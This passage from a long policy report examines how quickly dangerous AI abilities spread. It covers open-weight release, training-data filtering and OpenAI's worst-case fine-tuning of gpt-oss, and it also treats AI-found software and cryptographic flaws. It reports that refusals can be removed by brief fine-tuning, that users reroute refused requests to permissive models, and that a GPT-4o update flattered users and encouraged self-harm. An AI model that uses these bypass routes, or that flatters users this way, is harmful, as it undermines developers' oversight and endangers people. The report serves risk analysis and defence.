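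A simple formula can combine these routes with the risk of theft. Suppose that each route has a constant monthly rate λ (lambda) of ending the secret. The chance that a given route has not done so after *t* months is e^(−λt). If the routes are independent, the chance that none of them has done so is the product of these chances, which means adding up the rates:

P(still secret at t) = exp(−Σλt)

This example uses illustrative rates of 0.02 a month for theft and 0.15 a month for competitors catching up by any of the routes in this section. The theft rate corresponds to an average wait of 50 months, and there is no good public evidence to check it against. The catch-up rate corresponds to an average wait of 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7 months, which is close to the measured lags. Together the rates add up to 0.17 a month, so the chance that the secret survives six months is exp(−0.17 × 6), or 36%. Perfect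 security would remove the risk of theft and raise that chance to exp(−0.15 × 6), or 41%.

| Months | Both risks | Perfect security | Catching up at half the rate, same risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| 6 | 36% | 41% | 57% |
| 12 | 13% | 17% | 32% |
| 24 | 2% | 3% | 10% |

With these rates, slowing competitors down helps much more than preventing theft, though a developer has less control over its competitors than over its own security. It can keep its methods private, filter its model's answers and limit who may use the model, but it cannot stop another company from developing the same ability.

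The assumption of constant rates makes security look less useful than it probably is. Competitors are unlikely to catch up in the first week, since they need months to collect data and train a model. Suppose instead that they always catch up in the sixth month. Theft is the only danger for the first five months, and the capability has a 90% chance of staying secret throughout them. Perfect security would raise that chance to 100%, so defenders could count on having the full five-month lead to prepare.

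The routes also affect one another. A company that steals weights or methods can catch up faster, and a company that opens a public service makes its model easier to distill. One published discovery can bring several competitors up to the same level at once.

The formula also treats every loss as the same, although theft by one state doesn't make a model public. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so criminals may be no closer to having it. If only one theft in ten led to publication, the rate of public release through theft would be 0.002 a month. The capability would then have a 40% chance of still being out of public hands after six months, and perfect security would add only about half a percentage point. But a single secret theft may end a lead over a rival state, so security matters more to a developer worried about that rival than to one worried mainly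 about criminals.

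## What is lost when weights are released, and what can be removed first

Some of the companies that catch up with closed models publish their weights. Once they do, they have almost no control over how people use the model, but before release they can decide what it learns. If a developer could leave out only the dangerous knowledge, it would have much less reason to withhold the model.

### Controls that end at release

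| Control | With a closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can search records of use for suspicious patterns | It sees only the people who still use its own service |
| Filtering | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Users can run the model without the filters |
| Banning | The developer can close an account | Users need no account |
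| Repair | A corrected version reaches everyone at once | It reaches only those who choose to download it |
| Recall | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

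Anthropic's biology cases, mentioned earlier, show how much a developer can learn by monitoring the use of a closed model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and at escaping immunity. The application described the research as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It discovered a platform that gave dozens of biologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the users' location, and informed governments and other AI companies.

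In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its more capable models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that those two models had provided mostly clerical help.

If the weights had been released, the researchers could have run the model on their own computers, and Anthropic would have had no request to block and no account to investigate. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also attributes the discovery partly to Claude being a closed model.

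Even with these controls, the platform's operator was back within days, and changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. In another case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and no filter blocked it. Two toxin projects also went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It concluded that filters can't reliably detect a user's intent in advanced biology, and that it should offer its models' most powerful biological abilities only to users it has checked.

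Bans alone are therefore a poor measure of safety. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), but a banned user can often open another account. The chikungunya case suggests that one company's controls are less effective once a user can switch to a comparable model that lacks them. An open-weight model is the most convenient alternative because nobody can later take it away.

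### Trained refusals do not survive release

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can remove them by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* reports that at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo existing safeguards of this type. In the study's experiments on a small model, about 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two processors, so 500 steps would take roughly 50 minutes. Even fine-tuning a model on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled one of the best available safeguards.

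OpenAI got the same result with its own model, gpt-oss, cutting refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's general ability (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

Most people who want an unrestricted model do not have to remove a model's refusals themselves. CBS News searched Hugging Face using a term for models with their refusals removed and found more than 8,000 models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version.

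Some models have few refusals to remove. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. But another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of prompts that got past refusals in closed models from Google and xAI.

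### Filtering the training data

A refusal hides knowledge that the model still has. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch, with biology relevant to weapons as the knowledge to leave out. Their filter works as follows:

1. The researchers take 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subject and have an existing language model list the specialised terms in them.
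2. A simple program searches the whole training set for these terms. It keeps every document that contains fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the total.
3. A small language model, trained on examples that experts and other models have labelled, reads the remaining 8%. It estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted knowledge.
4. The researchers discard the documents that score above a chosen limit and return the others to the training set.
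5. They train a new model on what is left and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on everything.

The search in step 2 takes so little computing power that the whole filter needs less than 1% of the amount used for training. A developer can also skip steps 3 and 4 and discard everything the search finds. This catches more of the dangerous text but also removes more ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues used this shorter filter for most of the training data and tried both the shorter and full versions on the final part.

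Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

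The filtered models also resisted retraining far better than models with trained safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, the protection lasted through roughly 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. However, anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands.

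Finding suitable text may be harder. The collection used in the study is fairly harmless, yet it belongs to a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to produce. Dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. An attacker who already has it would have a much easier time, as happened with the filtered protein models.

The filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine could still use dangerous material that it finds online. *Deep Ignorance* argues that this would add little risk, since a person could use the same search engine. That argument is less convincing when the user is a beginner, who may need the model to explain the material.

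A second safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics, which made the models bad at using the passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

The experiment was small by current standards. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, could not process images and had not been trained to follow instructions. The tests measured factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

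### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

A developer that filters its training data must choose between a model with virology knowledge and one without, unless it can afford to train both. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a way to get both from one training run. They added a small group of extra weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use everything it has learned, but mostly or only the virology module changes. The virology knowledge collects in that module, which the developer can later delete.

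The researchers gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Each module can be on or off, so a single training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed knowledge and resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. It worked better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, which matters because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

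A developer could use this method to publish the weights without the sensitive modules and keep the full model for users it has checked. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei mentioned the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the work preliminary and notes that Claude does not use it. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text on a subject, not what it could do. After a module was deleted, larger models fell further behind their unfiltered equivalents than smaller models did, but they still had more knowledge of the removed subject than the smaller models.

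### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer that has filtered its training data still needs to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out by acting as the attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed a group with skilled engineers, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, which could retrain a finished model but could not train a similar one from scratch.

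The researchers first stopped the model from refusing requests. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to answer questions from several specialised datasets, including one in which it had to find deliberate errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles that require breaking into a test system or decoding hidden data.

The biology training raised the model's scores considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. But the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point, and remained worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's best open model.

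The hacking training made little difference. Both the trained model and o3 scored zero on simulated networks unless they received hints. Wallace and colleagues traced most failures to general weaknesses, such as using time poorly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that the release decision depended on. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model's capability to "High". OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Another open model already scored about as well on most of the tests, so an attacker who could not get gpt-oss would lose little by using that one. OpenAI therefore decided that the release added only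 a small risk.

The comparison was cautious in that OpenAI retrained only its own model and so probably underestimated what attackers could do with the others. But the test may also have understated the risk from OpenAI's model, because the simulated attackers used fairly simple tools and did not restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues warn that if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, a series of small steps could carry open models past "High" without any single release looking dangerous.

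The test also produced some evidence against weak filtering. Besides removing hazardous text, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's datasets. It had not done this for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two did about equally well on biology questions. A model can apparently learn as much from the remaining half. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that the effect of filtering depends heavily on how a developer does it.

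### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to remove part of a leading open-weight model's hacking ability before release. It had noticed that cybersecurity material had got into two late stages of training: mid-training, when a model studies selected text after its main training run, and reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the material from both stages but kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

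The resulting model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81.0% of the problems on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removals. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor, The Indian Express reports. Moonshot offered the model through its own service from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. During those 12 days, Moonshot could still have decided not to release the weights.

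Moonshot designed and ran the test itself. The two scores do not show how the model would do against a defended network, or how much retraining would restore the missing ability. It may not take much retraining. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the model probably retains whatever K3 learned about hacking in its main training run. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments resisted retraining because the unwanted text had been left out of their training from the beginning.

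Moonshot stated a modest goal, "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may also have had a legal reason to hold back, because China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the launch.

### Can filtering remove a skill?

Filtering has worked best on knowledge that comes from a few documents. A model that has never read about a particular virus can't easily work out the details from the rest of biology. O'Brien and colleagues say filtering does not reliably prevent general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, because they require no precise knowledge.

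Hacking is harder to classify. It involves some specialised facts, such as how certain attacks work, and a model without them will be slower or miss opportunities. But much of it is reading code closely, noticing mistakes, using tools and trying again after a failure, all of which programmers want a model to do well. Casper and colleagues therefore list it as an open question whether filtering can limit hacking without harming defensive security work.

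The evidence so far suggests that filtering can lower hacking ability but not remove it. General weaknesses held gpt-oss back, so a model that managed its time and tools better would probably have been a better hacker without any new hacking data. This may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro outdid its predecessor despite the removals. Anthropic also found in its own experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. If that is right, a developer could remove every document about hacking and still pass on much of the skill by training the model on reasoning and programming.

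The modular method removed cybersecurity knowledge from a small model, as measured by text-prediction tests, but the model may have lost only the vocabulary of hacking and kept the underlying skill. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

Filtering might still keep an open model somewhat behind the best closed ones, as Moonshot intends. But the closed models keep improving, so a policy of staying just behind them would allow Moonshot to release a model with greater hacking ability every few months.

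## What a delay buys, and the case of cyberattack

Filters, security and restricted release can slow the spread of a dangerous ability, but they probably can't stop it for good. Keeping a secret for a few months is still worthwhile if somebody uses that time to build a defence that works after the secret is out. Cyberattack is the case with the most evidence, because in 2026 companies withheld models that were good at hacking, as well as some of the weaknesses those models found.

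### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* against trying to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. She agrees that advanced models could help them attack a power grid or engineer a virus. But preventing this means restricting access to a fixed level of ability, which becomes cheaper to reach every year.

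She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, bombs still need a lot of enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says nuclear controls are enforceable only because of this physical bottleneck, and that enforcing them has still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

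Toner proposes instead to treat the lag between closed and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer". This buffer begins when people can clearly see that a dangerous ability is coming and ends when almost anyone can have it. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. To prepare for cyberattacks, she suggests helping power and water companies rework their security, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack.

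Better forecasts and tests can lengthen a buffer by starting it earlier, and keeping new models private for months or years can lengthen it by delaying its end. Toner therefore supports some secrecy, but only to gain time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a necessary complement to controls on the models.

Britain's AISI uses "preparation time" more narrowly to mean the period when defenders can use the most capable closed models before similar ability becomes available without the same safeguards. This requires the developer to give defenders access. If it withholds the model from everyone, defenders gain time but can't use the best tool to prepare. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack, which is also roughly how long defenders have.

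Toner admits that this may not be long enough. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or power companies may be very slow to change. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she doubts the world will cope.

### When publication helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when publishing a dangerous finding prevents more harm than it causes. Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the same thing anyway or could not use it. It helps defenders more if they did not already know about it, if a fix exists, and if they can get the fix to everyone at risk.

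Software usually does well on these tests. A programmer can often repair a flaw in days, and an automatic update can carry the repair to millions of computers. So security researchers commonly report a flaw privately, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that this practice would suit their field. No update can make people immune to convincing propaganda, for example, so telling everyone how to produce it may help attackers much more than defenders.

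Their argument implies that a secret should last as long as it takes to make and spread the fix. Keeping it longer leaves other defenders ignorant, and ending it sooner gives attackers a head start. The argument also implies that secrecy is least useful when attackers are about to make the discovery themselves.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The programmer jyn writes in *a year to fix security* that Glasswing and a similar programme called Daybreak worked with companies, foundations, governments and charities to repair software before open-weight models caught up. A few contractors used the model without permission, but most of the access went to people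 with software to defend.

The best-documented results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic says that in February an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 security flaws in Firefox, more than people reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws that the model found. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has had time to fix it.

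Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security flaws in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times its usual monthly rate.

Mozilla thinks this could end defenders' long-standing disadvantage, which is that they have to find every flaw while an attacker needs only one. When each flaw takes an expert months to find, a patient attacker can discover one that the defender has missed. If a model can find nearly every flaw cheaply, the defender can run it first and fix those flaws before an attacker uses them. Mozilla wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", and that it had found no kind of flaw that people could discover and Mythos could not.

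The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees, provided that defenders can write fixes and get them to users quickly. Mozilla can do this better than most because it has a full-time security team and Firefox updates itself. Much other software depends on a few volunteers or runs in machines that their owners rarely update. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed.

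When a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them, the list of unrepaired flaws must also be kept secret, because it is as useful to an attacker as the model. Restricting access to the model does not protect such lists once dozens of organisations hold them.

### Fixes that have not reached users

Repairing a flaw can also reveal it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what was wrong. Anyone who has not installed the update is then at risk. Mozilla therefore normally keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after an update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

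Writing an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to attack, used to be slow, skilled work. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or longer to exploit. To test how much its models shorten that time, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 repaired flaws in a part of Firefox. The model produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours. The first took less than an hour.

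If a user installs a fix D days after it becomes visible, and an attacker needs E days to turn it into an exploit, the user is exposed for D − E days when D is larger than E. Firefox's code is public, and in one case in Anthropic's study the fix was visible 18 days before users could get the update.

| Time the attacker needs | Exposure before the update is available |
|---|---|
| 30 days | None |
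| 7 days | 11 days |
| 1 hour | Nearly 18 days |

A few months later, attackers no longer needed a restricted model for this. Axios reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, then published the weights after a two-week delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai's delay was too short for most of the world to install fixes.

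In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that each exploit took the model 12 to 48 hours. Visiting a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read files on the victim's computer.

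Every attack also relied on an undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Firefox still had this serious flaw after Mozilla had used Mythos for five months, either because Mozilla's search had missed it or because later changes to the code had introduced it. Mozilla may still be right about the long run, but an open-weight model could find a flaw that the defenders had not found.

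Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Google's Chrome browser and failed. A better model might succeed, but the result suggests that good defences can still make an attack many times more expensive.

Some remedies require secrecy for only days. A developer can keep a security fix out of its public code until the update is ready, or release updates more often, as Mozilla did when it moved its smaller updates from monthly to weekly. Hiding the source code is not enough by itself. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on fixes for Windows, whose source code is secret, and the model identified 18 of 21 flaws in under six hours for about $2,200. Installing updates faster helps whether the source code is public or secret.

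### Government limits on access

Governments have begun to decide who may use these models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). One of them, Fable 5, had been available to the public. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) writes that Washington switched off Anthropic's most powerful model. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

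The order showed that a government can recall a closed model quickly, which it could not have done with open weights. But 19 days is not long enough to repair much software, and withdrawing a model takes it away from defenders as well as attackers. Such an order also cannot bind Z.ai or Moonshot. A June executive order may fit the idea of preparation time better, because under it the government asks companies for access to top models up to 30 days before release. Even then, the government gains little unless it passes what it learns to people who can repair software.

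In October China proposed export controls of its own on some AI hacking tools. If the final rules cover downloadable weights, they could lengthen the preparation time more than any American order could, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Such rules would also give the Chinese government a say in which foreign defenders could use those models.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

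Browser flaws are numerous and fairly easy to repair one at a time. The cryptography that protects much of the internet is far harder to replace, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide what to do about weaknesses in it.

Cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but working out the primes from the result can be practically impossible. Quantum computers, which are still under development, could reverse some of these calculations. The US standards institute NIST has therefore approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different mathematics.

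According to a joint statement that OpenAI published on 5 December, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some current methods while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they have limited which of their own staff can see the findings.

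Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, because a customer might get a model to repeat the discovery.

Anthropic withheld the results that were unsafe to discuss, but it had published another set. In November it privately showed several cryptographers its findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. One finding was a faster attack in theory, but it needed a quantum computer and helped only with keys much longer than anyone uses. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, and a group of more than 20 cryptographers confirmed that the results did not threaten current systems.

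Outsiders guessed at both secrets from gaps in what was published. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noticed before the announcements that AI companies had published many proofs but none about encryption, and he thought they were probably hiding such papers or selling them to the government. Georgy Flyorov drew a similar conclusion in 1942 when American journals stopped publishing on fission.

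The title of the main lattice paper also got out early. According to a timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the paper, posted a scrambled version of the title on 29 November. Somebody had unscrambled it by 7:10 the next morning.

Critics blamed the secrecy for a panic over harmless results. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, instead blames commentators who would not wait, and notes that forming the cryptographers' review group fed the rumours. Both explanations may be partly right. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies were hiding something harmless or something disastrous, and there turned out to be a more serious discovery as well as the harmless results.

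Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to systems in use. The NSA urged that national security systems move immediately to post-quantum cryptography. American authorities did not expect an immediate and widespread threat. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also saw no immediate danger but confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

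The NSA had reportedly gone further in private. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that the agency asked both companies to pause this research even before the rumours began. It wanted them to continue only with small, tightly defined teams working closely with the agency. The NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions about the request.

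*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosure but objects to slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people trust today's methods because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break them. She also doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories, so if American companies stop looking, others may find the next weakness first. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

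OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) describes this as a sign that the companies were continuing their tests.

The NSA's request has some merit, because every new finding is another secret that a spy could steal, and neither company's security is thought to be good enough against a capable state. Small teams would reduce that risk. A complete pause would be harder to justify, because defenders would learn less while attackers could still discover as much as before.

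### How long can the cryptographic secret last?

The two separate discoveries are the best evidence on this question. A single company that found a weakness might have been lucky or unusually far ahead, but two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third with a similar model could probably do it too. OpenAI and Anthropic have not made clear whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, any particular weakness is somewhat less likely to be rediscovered soon, but there may be more left to find.

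Something similar had happened in July. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had broken test keys for HAWK, a proposed signature method that nobody yet relied on. A separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked the same method with a different mathematical approach, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

A rough calculation shows how much the number of capable companies matters. Suppose each has a 10% chance of finding a given weakness in any month. With one such company besides the discoverers, the secret has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of lasting six months. With three, the chance falls to 15% (0.9¹⁸). The 10% is illustrative, and nobody outside the companies can estimate the true figure while they withhold the dates.

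The NSA's warning has probably raised it. Laboratories that had not been looking for such weaknesses now know that some exist, and that the post-quantum standards do not share them. They still don't know the method, but as Bostrom points out about announcements, knowing that something is possible encourages others to try. The government had to accept this because it could not persuade thousands of organisations to replace their cryptography without giving them a reason.

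Two things help keep the discoveries secret. The models that made them were unreleased, so competitors cannot buy access, and Chinese developers are generally some months behind. But a government that made the same discovery would have strong reason to say nothing and use it, so defenders might never learn that they had lost their head start.

The fix already exists, so the time needed is the time it takes to install it. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several years to move their own systems to it and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems earlier. That may be soon enough for them, but everyone else is much less likely to finish in time. According to ynet, Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, described the earlier general target as "something like 2032" and thought the world would probably have missed even that.

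The NSA said adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). New cryptography protects messages sent after the change, but not those that adversaries have already copied. For those, the delay helps only if their contents stop mattering before anyone can read them.

### Defences that take years

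Biology has no equivalent of an automatic software update. Amodei argues that biological defences take years to build, so a few months of secrecy, which may be long enough to fix software, is too short to prepare for a biological attack. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he explains that a virus spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise a response across whole populations. He is more hopeful that defence can keep up with attack in cybersecurity, given enough investment.

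| Weakness | Making the fix | Getting it to those at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in Firefox | Often days or weeks | Days or weeks, by automatic update |
| DNA screening that missed redesigned toxins | Ten months | A software update for DNA companies |
| Current cryptography | Replacement standards already exist | First half of 2027 for OpenAI and Anthropic; years for many others |
| Lack of immunity to a new virus | About 11 months for the first widely authorised COVID-19 vaccines | About another year to reach half the world's people |

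Developers, working from the virus's genome, produced COVID-19 vaccines exceptionally fast, but millions of people still died before they could get one. Nobody can make a vaccine against a virus that an attacker has yet to design, so preparations have to work against many possible threats. Toner suggests stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, drugs that work against a wide range of viruses, and factories that can quickly switch to making a new vaccine.

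A delay still helps with these projects, but only if it lasts long enough and somebody pays for them. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI's tests suggested its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. If open-weight models follow closed ones in biology with lags similar to those measured for other abilities, secrecy will stop working long before the defences are ready. A developer may then have good reason to withhold biological abilities for years, even if it would release hacking abilities after a few months. Restrictions on data and DNA orders also become more important, because they can still work after the models have spread.

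### Yudkowsky's objection

All these defences protect people from other people. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with an AI that its own developer cannot control, and in *AGI Ruin* he argues that delay alone does not solve that problem. Even if every leading developer holds back, progress in hardware and methods will let weaker and weaker groups build the same system. Restraint therefore only postpones the disaster unless somebody solves alignment in the meantime, meaning that they learn how to make such an AI reliably do what its makers intend. The only alternative he sees is to halt progress in both hardware and software everywhere.

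Toner largely accepts that her argument does not extend to this danger. People have long experience of adapting to new weapons and crimes, but none of facing machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work there. The objection does not weaken the case for delaying cyberattacks, because a repaired flaw in Firefox stays repaired whether or not anyone has solved alignment.

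For uncontrolled AI, one reply is that nobody knows how long alignment will take, so extra time improves the odds of solving it. If researchers had a constant 1% chance of solving it each month, a six-month delay would give them about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) and a two-year delay about 21%. Those odds are poor but worth having if the alternative is to go ahead without a solution.

Yudkowsky would dispute the 1%. He expects that methods which work on weaker systems will fail on one powerful enough to be dangerous, and that people will not survive the first failure and so cannot learn from it. If he is right, months of extra experiments on today's models may hardly change the odds. If researchers can learn something from weaker models that carries over to more powerful ones, the time is valuable, but only if the developer spends it on that research instead of on making the model more capable.

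A delay also gives developers time to improve containment, which does not require solving alignment. During its September pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own defences and then isolated frontier training more strictly. That makes it harder to lose control of today's models. Yudkowsky objects that later models may be able to find a way out that neither the company nor its agents have thought of.

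## What secrecy costs, and the case for open weights

A developer that withholds a model from attackers also withholds it from everybody else. Businesses have to rent a service they can't fully adapt, and outsiders have to take the developer's word about how dangerous the model is. These drawbacks became the subject of a political dispute in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nearly matched the best American models, and reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

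### The letter of 24 July 2026

The technology industry responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open weights. It had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Microsoft (2026), which hosts a copy, counted more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI also signed, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

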